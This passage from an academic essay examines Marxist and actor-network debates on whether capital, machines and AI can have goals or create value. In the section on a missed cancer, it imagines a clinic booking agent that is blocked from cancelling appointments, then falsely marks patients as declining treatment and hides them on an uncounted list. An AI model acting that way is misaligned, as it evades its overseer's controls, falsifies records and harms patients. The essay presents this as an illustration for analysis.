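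The model shows that capital and a learning program can be described in the same terms, but this is a weak result because the definition of an agent is so broad that even a coin satisfies it. Someone who tosses a coin to choose between two actions is following a rule that gives each a probability of one half, whatever the history. The model also cannot show that capital has a goal, because Carissimo and Korecki assume the goal in their tenth proposition, and they assign it to the holders of pools rather than to capital as a whole. They leave comparing the model with real economic crises to future work.

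They also deny that optimization involves any intent, whether in AI or in capital. A reader can find meaning in a language model's answer, as an economist can in a price, but they hold that nobody and nothing intended that meaning.

### The parity argument

Many Marxists do not treat capital and AI alike. They say that capital pursues growth even though it has no self and consists of what people do. Dean describes it as a headless process, and Blix and Glimmer speak of a "will without a willer". If such a process can pursue a goal, then an AI's lack of a self and the fact that people made it are not enough to show that it has no goals.

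The instrument view makes it hard to avoid attributing purposes to capital, because it holds that an AI carries out the purposes of capital or of its owners. Choosing "capital" attributes purposes to a process that no one directs. Choosing "owners" avoids this, but two of the owners in the mill example wanted dinners and yachts.

The argument does not show that any AI has a goal. A person can avoid its conclusion by denying that either capital or AI has purposes, as long as they then stop explaining what AI does by what capital wants. But the example of the mills suggests how a system could develop a direction that nobody chose. Competition preserves the firms that grow, and training strengthens whatever scored well, regardless of what the owners or developers intended.

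### The reply that only people act

Degen would reject the comparison at the start, because in Degen's view the automatic subject is not a "non-human actant" alongside people. Value belongs to a particular way of organizing social labor, so it is ultimately a product of human agency, although people don't recognize it as one. The economist Ludwig von Mises, a fierce opponent of socialism, viewed markets similarly. According to Lê in *A Conversation with Nick Land (Part 2)*, Mises accepted that the market is an emergent order but always traced it back to individuals' conscious decisions. On this view, capital's goal is only the sum of what people are compelled to do, and "capital seeks growth" is shorthand for that sum.

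Only people act in the two mills, but what they do can differ from what they want. Suppose both owners would rather spend most of their profit on dinners, but each reinvests nearly all of it for fear of the other. The mills grow, though both owners would have preferred the dinners. This fits the sociologist Hartmut Rosa's definition of alienation, reported in Logos' *The Market As Purgatory*, in which the market compels people, for their own survival, toward a goal they would never seek outside it. Describing the owners as "compelled" therefore brings back the aim that the reply was meant to remove, because nobody can say what they are compelled to do without mentioning growth.

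A better version of the reply is that people supply all of capital's intelligence. When a law closes one line of business, someone has to think of another. Capital's means change only when people change them, so perhaps it is an agent only figuratively. This is a fair objection to Camatte and Land, and to some extent to Wright.

The reply doesn't carry over to AI, however. When a language model's program fails a test and the model tries a different approach, no person has to think of the new approach. Degen argues that the apparent independence of AI hides the underpaid people who prepared its training data. These workers certainly deserve more notice than they get, but they finished their work before the model began the task, whereas the mill owners have to keep acting for capital to grow at all. If the reply succeeds, this dependence on people's continued action makes capital a poor example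 of a thing that pursues an end without a self, but the model doesn't depend on people in that way.

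## Marxists against theories that give things agency, 1984–2026

Degen denies that capital is a "non-human actant" working alongside people. The term comes from actor-network theory, an approach to sociology that Bruno Latour, Michel Callon and their colleagues developed in Paris in the 1980s. In his 1984 book on Louis Pasteur, Latour counted microbes among the actors in French public life, and later studies added doors, scallops and trains. Many Marxists consider treating things as actors a form of fetishism, and they had worked out their objections well before chatbots made people ask whether a machine could act on its own.

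### Speed bumps and scallops

In actor-network theory, an actor is anything that makes a difference to what happens. Latour (1992), in *Where are the missing masses?*, suggests finding out what a thing does by imagining what people would have to do without it. Without hinges, anyone who wanted to enter a building would have to knock a hole in the wall and then brick it up again. Visitors often leave doors open, so the owner must hire a porter or install an automatic closer. Latour calls handing a task to a person or device delegation.

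Latour gives a series of traffic examples in which people delegate work to things. A worker can wave a red flag to slow drivers near roadworks, a mechanical dummy can wave it instead, or a sign can replace them both. Engineers can also lay a bump across the road, which the French call a *gendarme couché*, a policeman lying down. Drivers can ignore a flag or a sign, but the bump slows anyone who doesn't want to damage their car's suspension. By Latour's test, the bump does the work of a police officer stationed there day and night, because a town that removed it might need one to get the same result.

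The speed bump can do all this without wanting anything. Editors who reprinted Latour's essay in an anthology explain that machines do not think or make decisions as people do, but that their behavior often plays a comparable role. The bump is also not an agent in the minimal sense, because it has no other way to slow a driver who steers around it. Latour writes that such devices "take over the selective attitudes of those who engineered them", which is close to the instrument view. But he also describes effects that nobody designed, such as a hydraulic door closer that shuts out small children and frail old people because it takes its energy from each visitor's push.

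Callon (1986), in *Some elements of a sociology of translation*, turned the approach into a rule, generalized symmetry, which requires observers to describe people and things in the same vocabulary. His case is the decline of scallops in St. Brieuc Bay, Brittany, during the 1970s. Three marine biologists had seen growers in Japan protect scallop larvae in netted bags hung in the sea. For the method to work in Brittany, the larvae had to attach to a support inside the bags, and the fishermen had to leave the young scallops alone. Callon writes that the researchers had to "negotiate" with the larvae over depth, currents and materials. Larvae grew slowly on straw, for example. He compares counting the attached larvae to counting votes, because in both cases a few individuals represent a silent mass.

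The project failed when the larvae stopped attaching themselves and, shortly before Christmas, the fishermen dredged the protected beds. Callon describes both as dissidence. Using one word for both makes it clear that the plan depended on the larvae as much as on the fishermen. But only the fishermen had agreed to the plan, through their representatives, so the biologists had grounds to reproach only them.

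### Vibrant matter and the cyborg

New materialism is a later and looser movement in the humanities that drew on Latour. Oppermann, who writes about literature and the environment, says its central claim is that matter in every form is "agentic". In *Vibrant Matter* (2010), the political theorist Jane Bennett takes from Spinoza the idea that every body strives to keep itself going. She combines it with Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari's concept of the "assemblage", a grouping of very different things that has effects of its own although nothing in it controls the whole.

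Her main example is the blackout of August 14, 2003, which cut off power to 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Several generators in Ohio and Michigan shut down for unrelated reasons. A brush fire burned one transmission line, others touched trees, and the remaining lines became overloaded. Twenty generators along Lake Erie disconnected within a minute.

Bennett traces part of the cause to a shortage of reactive power, which keeps up the voltage that the whole system needs but does not turn motors. It is hard to send over long distances, and a plant that produces it has less ordinary power to sell. In 1992 Congress opened the way to long-distance trading in electricity, which loaded the lines more heavily and so used up more reactive power, but no company could make money by supplying it. Bennett's list of actors therefore includes Congress and FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company,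 along with the trees, the fire and the electrons. She concludes that blame "will not quite stick" to such a group.

She also writes that electricity sometimes "chooses its path on the spot". When the lines south of Lake Erie failed, the current reversed and flowed around the lake through Pennsylvania, New York and Ontario into Michigan. An engineer can predict this from the circuit, even though it looks like an agent getting around an obstacle. If two lines connect the same points and one has twice the resistance of the other, it carries half as much current. If one line fails, the other carries all the current. Alternating current follows a more complicated version of the same rule. Supposing that the current wants to reach Michigan would not improve the prediction.

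The biologist and feminist theorist Donna Haraway reached a similar position from within socialism. Her *Cyborg Manifesto* of 1985 describes people as cyborgs, hybrids of organism and machine, and urges socialist feminists to give up the sharp lines between humans, animals and machines. She pays much more attention to labor than Latour does, including the labor of women in Asia who assembled electronics. She calls cyborgs the illegitimate offspring of militarism and patriarchal capitalism, and adds that such offspring are often "exceedingly unfaithful to their origins". If she is right, a thing's origin in capital does not determine whom or what it will serve. But her cyborgs are part human, and the human part could account for their unfaithfulness, so the essay doesn't show that a machine alone could be unfaithful.

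### Hornborg and the kicked dog

The anthropologist Alf Hornborg (2021), in *Los objetos no tienen deseos* (a Spanish translation of "Objects Don't Have Desires"), argues that these writers confuse having agency with having effects. He is especially critical of Latour's book about Aramis, an automated transit system that Paris planned but never built. According to the book's cover, technological innovation has needs and desires, "especially a desire to be born". Hornborg had already stated his own view in the title of an earlier article, *Artifacts have consequences, not agency*.

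Hornborg explains the difference with an example adapted from the anthropologist Gregory Bateson. A kicked stone goes where the kick sends it, but a kicked dog may run away or bite, and Hornborg counts this ability to choose a response as agency. He therefore accepts that animals have agency and draws the line between living and non-living things. For him, treating non-living things as alive is what Marx meant by fetishism.

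Hornborg also thinks Marxists have not taken the idea of fetishism far enough. In *Submitting to Objects*, he extends it from commodities to machines, which seem productive in themselves although they depend on unequal trade between regions. He argues that market prices make this trade look fair even when one side gives up far more labor, land and energy than it receives. In *Alf Hornborg on Technology as Fetish*, he complains that Marxists, like mainstream economists, attribute a machine's power to its own properties and its designers' ingenuity.

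This may well explain why some regions have machines and others do not. Like Marx's account of a machine's value, it explains much less about how the machine behaves once it is running. Language models need electricity and imported chips, but people need food, often from abroad, and still have aims.

Stones and door closers fail both of Hornborg's conditions, since they are not alive and cannot choose a response. A machine that selected among several possible responses would fail only the first condition. Hornborg would then have to decide whether being alive matters in itself or only because living things were once the only things that could choose, a question he could leave open when answering Latour about an unbuilt train.

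### Malm and the question of blame

Andreas Malm, who works in the same field as Hornborg at Lund University, reserves agency for people. He argues in *The Progress of This Storm* (2018) that agency requires intention and that resistance is conceivable only if humans have a unique kind of agency. His earlier book, *Fossil Capital*, gives the historical case. British mill owners switched from water power to steam, even though water was cheaper, because steam let them build in towns, where workers were plentiful. This was possible only because coal can be transported, but the owners made the decision.

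According to a review in La Vie des idées (2023), Malm holds "fossil capitalism" responsible for global warming and sees Latour's mixing of nature and society as an obstacle to stopping it. His reason, according to a reader's account of his book for Climate & Capitalism (2018), is that people cannot fight climate change if they cannot recognize which humans are behind it.

The blackout suggests that the worry is justified. Bennett quotes a FirstEnergy spokesman who tried to minimize the company's role by pointing to large, unplanned movements of power along routes other than the intended one. A company under suspicion thus blamed the electricity, much as Bennett's theory would allow. Cubitt (2010) accuses her of leaving out the deregulated energy market and compares the case with California, which had 38 rolling blackouts between December 2000 and June 2001, after Enron had pressed legislators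 for deregulation. The state had previously had only one serious blackout.

Cubitt's accusation is unfair to Bennett's book, which explains the effects of deregulation rather well. She says that preventing future blackouts will depend on Congress having the courage to resist the industry. But she adds that reactive power "will also have to do its part", although only people can be summoned to court or change a law.

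But the argument from blame cannot establish what has agency, because a theory can be politically inconvenient and true. A theory can also attribute agency to things without excusing people. If a dog bites a visitor, people can agree that the dog did it and still hold the owner responsible for leaving the gate open. The argument does work against people who blame only the machine, whether or not the machine is an agent.

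### Replies from both camps

Latour's followers can answer that Marxists take the durability of power for granted. Latour and the primatologist Shirley Strum compared human societies with baboon troops, which have few objects to stabilize their relations. People have walls, locks and account books, so an arrangement can last after those who made it have left. Hornborg accepts that artifacts make larger societies possible but denies that they instigate the inequalities within them. The two sides agree on most of the facts. Marx also knew that machinery strengthened owners' hold over their workers, but he still held the owners responsible.

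Choat therefore argues that new materialists have often attacked a caricature of historical materialism, Marx's approach to history. Historical materialism shares many of their aims and anticipated many of their insights, but its subject is the material conditions of a particular period rather than the nature of matter. Pinch, a sociologist of technology, uses traffic-calming devices to argue, without relying on Marx, that his field should study intention and meaning again.

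Marxists have criticized Malm too. The review article *Crossing a twister* accuses him of relapsing into the traditional materialism that Marx rejected and of fixating on fossil fuels. A more sympathetic reading, *In the Heat of this Ongoing Past*, notes that the historical materialism he represents developed partly through arguments with Latour.

The accusation of relapse concerns Malm's claim in *Against Hybridism* that historical materialism is a "property dualism", in which social and natural relations are made of the same kind of substance but have different properties. If agency is a property that some arrangements of matter have and others lack, being made of silicon does not rule it out. Malm would need a further argument to show that no machine could ever have intentions, because evidence about coal cannot establish that.

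### Fox's attempt to join the two

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Black Hole of Capitalism* (2024), the sociologist Nick Fox applies new materialism to AI and capitalism, a subject Marxists care about. He uses Deleuze and Guattari's account of capitalism as free flows of money, goods and labor. For each AI system, he asks which people and things come together, how they affect one another, what each can do as a result, and how power flows among them.

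Fox examines four systems. A tool from the Oxford company Optellum estimates the risk that a spot on a lung scan is cancerous. Netflix's recommender suggests what to watch. A program at the bank JPMorgan Chase works out which company a news story or an invoice refers to. The fourth, from manufacturing research, matches designs to suitable 3D-printing processes, and 97 percent of its decisions were correct in a test on new designs. Fox finds that all four promise better results and lower costs, usually by replacing human labor, and help their users compete. He concludes that AI strengthens a capitalist "black hole" that draws in more and more of human life.

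Fox attributes this pull to supply and demand, which he calls "more-than-human" because they operate beyond anyone's intention. For example, makers of cutlery and surgical instruments compete for stainless steel because it resists rust. Marxists who speak of the mute compulsion of economic relations mean something similar, and Fox could have used their terms with little loss to his analysis of the four systems. His proposed remedies, such as cooperatives, price controls and public ownership of essential services, are milder than those of the Marxists.

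Fox also replies to critics who say that a theory without social structures cannot explain why inequalities of class, race and gender persist. He cites new materialist studies of each. He answers the complaint that the approach neglects the human practice at the center of Marx's work by saying that its critics overlook Deleuze and Guattari. This is a fair answer about capitalism, since they wrote about it at length.

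The study is less helpful on whether an AI could act against its owners. Fox argues that nobody can know what an AI can do without examining what it interacts with, which seems to leave the question open. But in a footnote, Fox adopts a definition of AI as systems that learn from data "to achieve predetermined organizational and societal goals". This definition excludes any goal that nobody set in advance, and Fox's four systems all do roughly what their owners want.

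### A missed cancer

Suppose a clinic uses a tool like the one for lung scans, and the tool gives a cancerous spot a low score. The clinic schedules another scan in a year instead of a biopsy, and by then the cancer has spread.

An actor-network theorist would trace the score through the clinic, from the scanner and the training images to the cutoff between low and high risk, the booking software, and the radiologist who has learned to trust the number. The training images could matter a great deal. Optellum trained its tool on 14,761 benign spots and 932 malignant ones. On those spots, a program that called every one benign would be right 94 percent of the time and miss every cancer, so a developer who looked only at overall accuracy could be badly misled. An investigator who considered only the owner's motives might never notice this. But the patient's family could not work out whom to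 sue from a list of everything that made a difference.

A Marxist would ask who chose the cutoff, and whether the clinic had stopped paying a second radiologist to check the scans. If investors wanted faster growth and the clinic wanted to save on wages, those motives would help explain why nobody caught the mistake and show who could have acted differently. They would not explain why the tool misread this scan and not the one before it. The company, the clinic and the investors all wanted a correct score, if only because missed cancers are bad for business. To explain the misreading, someone would have to examine the model, which might have learned, for example, to associate one make of scanner with healthy patients.

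Neither account depends on the tool having pursued a goal, and it probably didn't. It receives an image and returns a number. If the radiologist ignores the number, the tool does not try to persuade her or change the patient's record.

Suppose the clinic also gives an AI agent access to its booking system and tells it to shorten the waiting list. The agent starts canceling appointments, and the manager withdraws its permission to do so. It then marks patients as having declined treatment, and when she blocks that too, it moves them to a list that nobody counts. Experiments would have to show whether real systems behave this way. But this behavior would differ from the scan tool's mistake, because the manager could predict that the agent would respond to each block by looking for another way to shorten the list. She would need to know this to stop it, regardless of who owned the agent or how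 much the clinic had saved by installing it.

### Thin and thick agency

Latour counts anything that makes a difference as an actor. The speed bump, the scan tool and the booking agent all qualify, so his concept does not help the manager work out which one will look for a way around her. Malm's concept does not help her either, because it requires the kind of intention that makes a person answerable for what they do, and none of the three has that. Hornborg's dog meets a standard between these two, but he grants this kind of agency only to living things.

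The question about a misaligned AI also lies between them. It concerns the pursuit of goals, so it requires agency only in the minimal sense. A dog has that kind of agency, though it is not answerable to anyone, and a speed bump does not. Latour's followers therefore cannot show that rogue AI is a danger by pointing out that machines are actors, because they count speed bumps as actors too. Malm's followers point out that only people are responsible, but this does not rule out the danger, because the manager responsible for the booking agent would still have to work out what it was going to try next.

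## Whether a machine could ever create value, 1997–2026

Marxists who refuse to call a machine an actor also distinguish it from people on economic grounds. In Marx's theory, a machine passes its own value on to the product and adds no new value, while a worker can add more value than the wage is worth. This claim was easy to defend when each machine did only a few things. Once AI systems could write, translate and program, Marxists found it harder to say what workers had that machines lacked. They have given several incompatible answers since the 1990s. Some have also treated the question of value as if it settled whether a machine can want anything.

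### Why labor and not ovens or oil

The usual argument, as Ross (2021) explains it in *Transhumanism As the Evolution of the Real Subsumption of Labour Under Capital*, is that the capacity to work, which employers buy, is the only commodity that produces more value than it costs. A machine such as a baker's oven only passes on its own cost.

Critics reply that the same reasoning works for other inputs. Suppose that producing 100 barrels of oil uses up 80, counting the oil that went into the steel and the trucks. Oil then yields a surplus of 20 barrels, and an accountant who measured every cost in oil could call oil the source of profit. The American philosopher Caffentzis (2008), in *From the Grundrisse to Capital and Beyond*, attributes this argument to followers of the economist Piero Sraffa, who think iron or oil would do as well as labor. Cockshott and Renaud (2016) give an empirical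 answer, concluding that labor matches prices better than the other possible sources of value they considered. Their result is a good reason to measure today's economy in labor, but it can't show what would happen if machines did nearly all the work.

Critics also cannot refute Marx by pointing to a profitable factory with hardly any workers. Caffentzis explains that, in the third volume of *Capital*, firms share the total surplus value in proportion to the capital they invest. Suppose garment workshops invest £100, of which £80 is wages, and power stations invest £100, of which £10 is wages. If workers everywhere create a pound of surplus value for each pound of wages, the workshops produce £80 of it and the power stations £10. Investors move toward the higher return until prices adjust and each group earns £45. The owner of a power station then sees a 45 percent return on what is mostly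 machinery, and so credits the machinery. The theory can accommodate any automated firm in this way, so no single firm can count as evidence against it.

### Caffentzis and the power to refuse

In 1997 Caffentzis published *Why Machines Cannot Create Value*, partly to answer Jeremy Rifkin's book *The End of Work*, which predicted production with almost no workers. He recalled that experts had told his generation the same thing thirty years earlier and warned that the real difficulty would be filling their free time.

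Marx knew levers and steam engines, but Caffentzis also considered the machine that Alan Turing described in 1936, which can carry out any procedure that somebody can spell out in exact steps. After Turing, a Marxist could no longer assume that mental or skilled work was safe from mechanization. But if a machine might copy anything a worker does, no particular skill can explain why only the worker creates value. Caffentzis concluded that the explanation must lie in workers' ability to refuse to work.

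In another essay, in the Spanish collection *En letras de sangre y fuego*, Caffentzis describes how workers withhold their labor. They slow down the assembly line, strike to jointly delay the sale of their labor, or walk away. Employers respond with supervision, industrial psychology and sometimes the police. Most strikes end with everyone back at work on slightly different terms. An employer therefore can't count on getting a fixed amount of work for a day's wages, whereas a mill owner can count on a set number of revolutions from an engine.

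This argument doesn't depend on any limit to what machines can do, so progress in AI has not weakened it. But the ability to refuse cannot be enough to create value. Marx complained that a horse has a head of its own, yet no Marxist thinks a horse creates surplus value. A horse can't bargain for more oats, though, and if bargaining is what matters, a machine that could hold out for better terms would create value. Caffentzis gives a reason why the machines of 1997 created no value, but it would not apply to every possible machine.

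### The android that earns a wage

The media scholar Atle Mikkola Kjøsen imagined a machine of this kind in a 2013 paper, "Do Androids Dream of Surplus Value?" In New Proposals (2021), he and James Steinhoff describe the paper as an attempt to subject Marx's theory of value to a vision of an android future. An android here is a robot with roughly human abilities.

Marx set two conditions for selling one's capacity to work. The seller must own it and sell it only for a limited time, because anyone who sold it permanently would become a slave. The seller must also have no other means of making a living. Marx was writing about human beings, but neither condition requires a human body. Kjøsen concludes that an android that met both conditions could be a source of surplus value, and that capitalism without human beings is therefore at least conceivable.

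Suppose every worker is an android, and the electricity, parts and repairs that keep one running for a day take six hours of android labor to produce. An android works twenty hours for a wage that buys these things, and its employer gains fourteen hours of surplus labor. Now suppose one employer buys an android outright. It works the same twenty hours and makes the same movements, but it has become fixed capital. On the usual Marxist account, it only passes on the cost of its construction and upkeep to what it produces.

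Socialist Studies' *The Night Shift* cites Kjøsen's paper for what looks like the opposite view, that even sophisticated robots are dead labor and that a world where self-replicating robots did all the work would not be capitalist. The two views are compatible if somebody owns those robots, whereas the wage-earning androids own themselves.

The weak point of the thought experiment is how an android would come to own itself. Its manufacturer would have to give up a very expensive product, and courts would have to enforce the android's contracts. Companies that sell AI services have good reason to keep the systems as property. A traditional Marxist can also object that value is a relation between people, so whatever androids exchanged would not be value. But the androids' employers would still have to cut costs or go bankrupt, and it is hard to see what calling it something other than value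 would explain.

### Artificial general intelligence in *Inhuman Power*

In *Inhuman Power* (2019), Kjøsen and Steinhoff joined the media theorist Nick Dyer-Witheford to apply the idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do almost any mental work that people do. They treat the AI of their own time as fixed capital. According to Khreiche (2020), in *Book Review*, they expect this AI to become a "means of cognition", which firms would rely on as they rely on railways or electricity.

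*Inhuman Power* suggests that AGI, unlike other machines, might create value. Khreiche reports that the book uses research on animals and machine learning to challenge Marx's assumption that certain abilities are exclusively human. One of its examples is AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and which the book takes as a challenge to the idea that only people are creative. If AGI had every ability that employers hire people for, it could in principle be variable capital, the part of capital that creates surplus value. Capital would then no longer need human workers, and humanity would be "outdated hardware". The publisher's summary on the book's Powell's page adds another possibility, in which people become transhumans who work for wages until the heat death of the universe. It presents communist revolution as the only way to avoid either fate.

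AlphaGo is evidence of what a machine can do, but not of whether anybody would pay one a wage. But the book's warning hardly depends on the wage. If AGI remained property, it would create no value in Marx's sense, but the people it replaced would be just as unemployed. The warning also doesn't require an AGI that disobeys, because machines that did exactly what their owners wanted could still leave most people with nothing to sell.

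### Wright's taxi driver in a box

The economist Ian Wright, who describes capital as a control system, offers a different defense of Marx's claim that machines don't create value. In *Why Machines Don't Create Value* (2021), he imagines a taxi driver hidden in a box. Customers tell the box where to go and pay by card. The company then replaces the driver with a robot that drives identically and costs as much to run as the driver's wage. The customers notice nothing and the company's profit does not change, so if the driver was creating surplus value, the robot seems to create it too.

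Wright rejects all the usual Marxist replies to such cases. One is that value is a relation between people, which Wright says only repeats the theory being tested. Another is that people built the robot, but Wright points out that they used earlier machines. A third is that workers can refuse to work, but Wright answers that machines break down and some shut themselves off before they overheat. The comparison is incomplete, because an owner can repair a stopped machine but has to reach an agreement with a striker. Wright is right, though, that a stoppage explains only why value is sometimes not produced. The last reply cites Marx's architect, who pictures a building before he builds it. Wright grants that animals and sophisticated robots also make plans and follow "goals of a kind", but thinks planning makes no difference to surplus value.

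Wright's own reply is that the test is too short. Suppose Uber switches to robots, Lyft keeps its human drivers, and people start ordering meals from restaurants. The human drivers notice and begin delivering food between passengers, but the robots don't, so Lyft's profits rise above Uber's. According to Wright, people have universal causal powers, because in any job they can find ways to work harder or smarter, while a machine has only the particular powers its task requires. On this reading, Marx's theory is about what changes the level of profit, and a robot can only maintain it.

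Cosmonaut's *The Relevance of Marx's Value Theory in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) objects that Wright badly misrepresents Marx, and the complaint seems fair on at least one point. In *Capital*'s account, a driver who follows the same route for thirty years creates surplus value every day without having a new idea. Wright acknowledges that most workers mostly repeat themselves. The reply explains why Lyft's profits grow, but not why a routine day's driving creates value when a person does it but not when a robot does.

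Wright's reply also depends on what machines can't do, and that has changed since 2021. A language model given a taxi company's records and told to raise revenue could easily suggest delivering food. The AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture that OpenAI released in October 2026 uses a construction that Dana Moshkovitz judged completely new, according to Scott Aaronson. Wright allowed for such a change and proposed the term "hybrid capital" for machines that could find new sources of profit for a time before their limits showed. By this criterion, some AI systems have probably begun to create value.

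### Song's model of full replacement

Song (2026), in *AGI and the Limits of Value Production*, assumes instead that AGI never creates value, however capable it becomes, and calculates what would follow. The economy has *L* units of work, and AGI has replaced a share α of them. People do the remaining (1 − α)*L*. Each unit of their work creates new value φ and earns a wage *w*, so surplus value is

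*s* = (φ − *w*)(1 − α)*L*.

Capitalists spend *c*₀ on older equipment, *m* on AGI for each unit of work it replaces, and *w* on each unit that people still do. The rate of profit is surplus value divided by all this spending:

*r* = *s* / (*c*₀ + *m*α*L* + *w*(1 − α)*L*).

Song's numerical example starts with 100 units of work, a wage of 1 and older equipment worth 40. Each unit of human work creates 2.2 in new value. If AGI costs exactly as much as the worker it replaces (*m* = 1), the formulas give these results:

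| Work replaced | New value | Wages | Surplus value | Capital spent | Rate of profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 220 | 100 | 120 | 140 | 85.7% |
| 50% | 110 | 50 | 60 | 140 | 42.9% |
| 90% | 22 | 10 | 12 | 140 | 8.6% |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 140 | 0% |

Cheaper AGI slows the fall in the rate of profit. If AGI cost a tenth of a wage, the rate would be about 20 percent once 90 percent of workers had been replaced. Lower wages help less, because the remaining workers create only 22 in new value even if they are paid nothing. Caffentzis considers a more extreme case, in which workers live on air and never sleep, and notes that the rate still falls eventually because so few workers remain.

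In Song's full simulation, AGI gets cheaper over time, employers adopt it gradually, and new kinds of work add about 1 percent to the total in each period. The rate of profit first rises from 85.7 to 91.5 percent, because employers have replaced almost nobody and more people are working with the same equipment as before. It then falls to 77.8 percent by period 31, when AGI becomes as cheap as a worker, and to 0.3 percent by period 59. Human work shrinks whenever AGI takes over the remaining work faster than new work appears.

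The fall in new value follows directly from Song's assumption, but the fall in the rate of profit also depends on the older equipment, which the simulation values at 40 throughout. In Marx's theory, equipment is worth the labor needed to replace it now, so AGI that helped build equipment would make the existing stock less valuable. If both the old equipment and the AGI lost nine-tenths of their value, the rate of profit at 90 percent replacement would be about 52 percent, although new value would still be only 22.

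The same formulas can represent Kjøsen's androids. If each unit of AGI work earns a wage of 1 and creates 2.2 in new value, every row of the table has new value of 220 and a profit rate of 85.7 percent. The machines do the same work in both versions, and only their economic status differs. The model therefore can't show whether AGI creates value, because Song had to decide that before calculating anything. It also has no variable for what an AGI tries to do, so two systems with the same cost and abilities are identical in the formulas, even if one is pursuing something its owner never asked for.

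### Creating value and having goals

For most Marxists, whether a system creates value depends on a social relation such as the wage, while whether it pursues a goal depends on how it behaves. Marx separated value from behavior when he wrote about people. In *Capital*, a schoolmaster produces surplus value if he works to enrich the school's owner, who has invested in a teaching factory instead of a sausage factory. If he gives the same lesson to his own children at home, he creates no value, though he is trying just as hard to teach them.

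A machine that creates no value could likewise have a goal of its own, though some, such as a loom, have none. If a clinic's booking agent kept finding ways around its manager to shorten the waiting list, it would remain fixed capital, as would an agent that pursued something nobody had asked for.

A machine that did create value could also have either goals of its own or only the goals people gave it. One wage-earning android might spend its nights on a project that nobody gave it. Another might want only what its manufacturer designed it to want, such as steady work and enough money for repairs. Even if it went on strike for higher pay, it would be pursuing a goal that its manufacturer chose. Wright's hybrid capital could also lack goals of its own, if it looked for new sources of profit only because its owner told it to.

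Caffentzis's argument connects whether a machine can create value to whether it can have goals, since anything that refuses work presumably prefers some other outcome. If only things that can refuse work create value, then whatever creates value has aims of some kind, though possibly not its own. But supporters of the instrument view would need the reverse, that whatever creates no value has no aims, and Marx's stubborn horse has aims yet creates no value.

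Several writers nevertheless move from one question to the other. The blogger Sandwichman, in *Post Post Work Post*, argues that robots cannot create value because they have no autonomy to give up and no desire for time off, and concludes, "Robots are already dead." Marx called labor "dead" when somebody had already done it, but Sandwichman uses the word for something that wants nothing. Calling a robot dead labor isn't evidence that it wants nothing, though that may well be true.

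*Labour, Machines and Energy in Capital's Ecology* (Lohmann 2026) proposes that the contradiction between living and dead labor can illuminate every aspect of the current AI crisis. Lohmann includes the claim that developers might reach AGI through scaling (building larger models with more data and computing power), which he calls false propaganda. He draws on research in biology, robotics and other fields about how living things move and follow rules. That research could be relevant to what machines can do, but the labor categories could not be, because a system that did every human job would still be dead labor if a company owned it.

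Ross, by contrast, attributes aims to dead labor in general, writing that it is now "deliberately and explicitly attempting to attain the basic attributes of life." Companies are trying to build lifelike machines, and a particular machine might have aims too, but dead labor is an economic category that includes bricks as well as robots.

Wright mostly keeps the questions apart, but ends by predicting that machines with all of our powers would probably not take orders from us. This may be true, but the ability to create value is no evidence for it, since very capable people routinely take orders at work, and an ox sometimes refuses them even though it creates no value.

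## AI as accumulated social labor, from the Italian workerists to 2026

Marxists disagree about whether an AI could create value, but most agree that companies make AI out of other people's work. It is harder to explain how that work gets into the machine and how much of the machine's behavior it accounts for. Around 1960, Italian militants began to study how machines take up workers' knowledge, and the philosopher Matteo Pasquinelli has since built a theory of AI partly on their findings.

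### Panzieri and Alquati in the factory

Raniero Panzieri, who sat on the Italian Socialist Party's central committee in the 1950s, quarreled with the party's leaders, moved to Turin and helped found the journal *Quaderni Rossi* (Red Notebooks). The writers around it became known as workerists because they saw workers' struggles as the main force behind capitalist innovation. In the first issue, in 1961, Panzieri attacked labor-movement writers he called objectivists, who thought modern factory methods were rational in themselves and needed only protection from capitalist misuse. One of them defended Methods-Time Measurement, which sets a standard time for each small movement a worker makes, by arguing that a technician who studies times must also study methods.

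Panzieri, in *The capitalist use of machinery*, replied that there was no neutral technology to misuse, because "capital has determined technological development". He warned that employers could use automation to strengthen their authority in the factory. Marx had blamed capital's use of machines rather than the machines themselves, but Panzieri thought the capitalist use was built into their design. The self-acting mule, which helped employers do without skilled spinners, supports his case well, but his claim is harder to apply to a part like a ball bearing.

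Panzieri repeated Marx's remark that the automaton has a will in the person of the capitalist, and the only plan he found in machinery was the employer's. He did not ask whether a machine could have aims. His position is close to the instrument view, but like Marx he was writing about machines whose movements engineers had fixed in advance.

Romano Alquati studied the Olivetti works at Ivrea, which made typewriters and calculators and in 1959 launched the Elea 9003, one of the first commercial computers built with transistors. He interviewed workers individually and in groups and involved them in the research. In an article translated into English as *Organic Composition of Capital and Labor-Power at Olivetti* (Viewpoint Magazine, 2013), he complains that a critic had made the inquiry look like the work of sociologists, though Socialist and Communist activists in the factory had done much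 of it.

Alquati found that information moved through the plant in two directions. Managers used what he called control information to watch the assembly line. Workers produced "valorizing information", the small judgments that give a product its form. Suppose a woman assembling typewriters feels a key stick, bends the bar and tries it again. If she reports the fault, the office changes the specification so that the next batch of bars fits, and what she found out becomes part of the company's methods. Pasquinelli (2023), in *The Labour of Information*, reports that Alquati considered such "micro-decisions" the most important part of the work, and suggests that he was probably the first to bring numerical information into the definition of labor.

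### Virno and the knowledge that stays in people

The workerists also read Marx's Fragment on Machines, which mentions the general intellect only once. Nigro, in *General Intellect*, explains why some of them refused to equate the general intellect with fixed capital. If all social knowledge ends up in machines, then according to the Fragment, machines will replace workers and so free them from wages. Socialists had long hoped for this, but it had not happened.

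Paolo Virno wrote in 1990 that the idea should reach "far beyond the kind of knowledge which is materialized in fixed capital" and include the knowledge people use to communicate and do intellectual work together. A receptionist who calms an angry guest uses this knowledge, and the hotel can't keep it when the receptionist goes home. Several of Virno's allies hoped that workers with such abilities would become a new political force and take over the wealth they produced. Nigro writes that by the end of the 1990s it was clear that no such force had emerged.

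In *Beyond the Fragment*, Pitts (2017) disputes the theory that labor time can no longer measure value, which its supporters took as a sign of approaching communism. Pitts argues that value is a social form resting on class antagonism, so a change in the kind of work people do does not eliminate it.

Language models complicate Virno's claim that the general intellect also exists in people. In 1990 no machine could hold much of a conversation. Companies have since transferred much of that ability into fixed capital by training models on records of what people wrote to one another. The receptionist still has her skill, so Virno was right, but an employer can now buy something similar elsewhere.

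### From logarithm tables to the Perceptron

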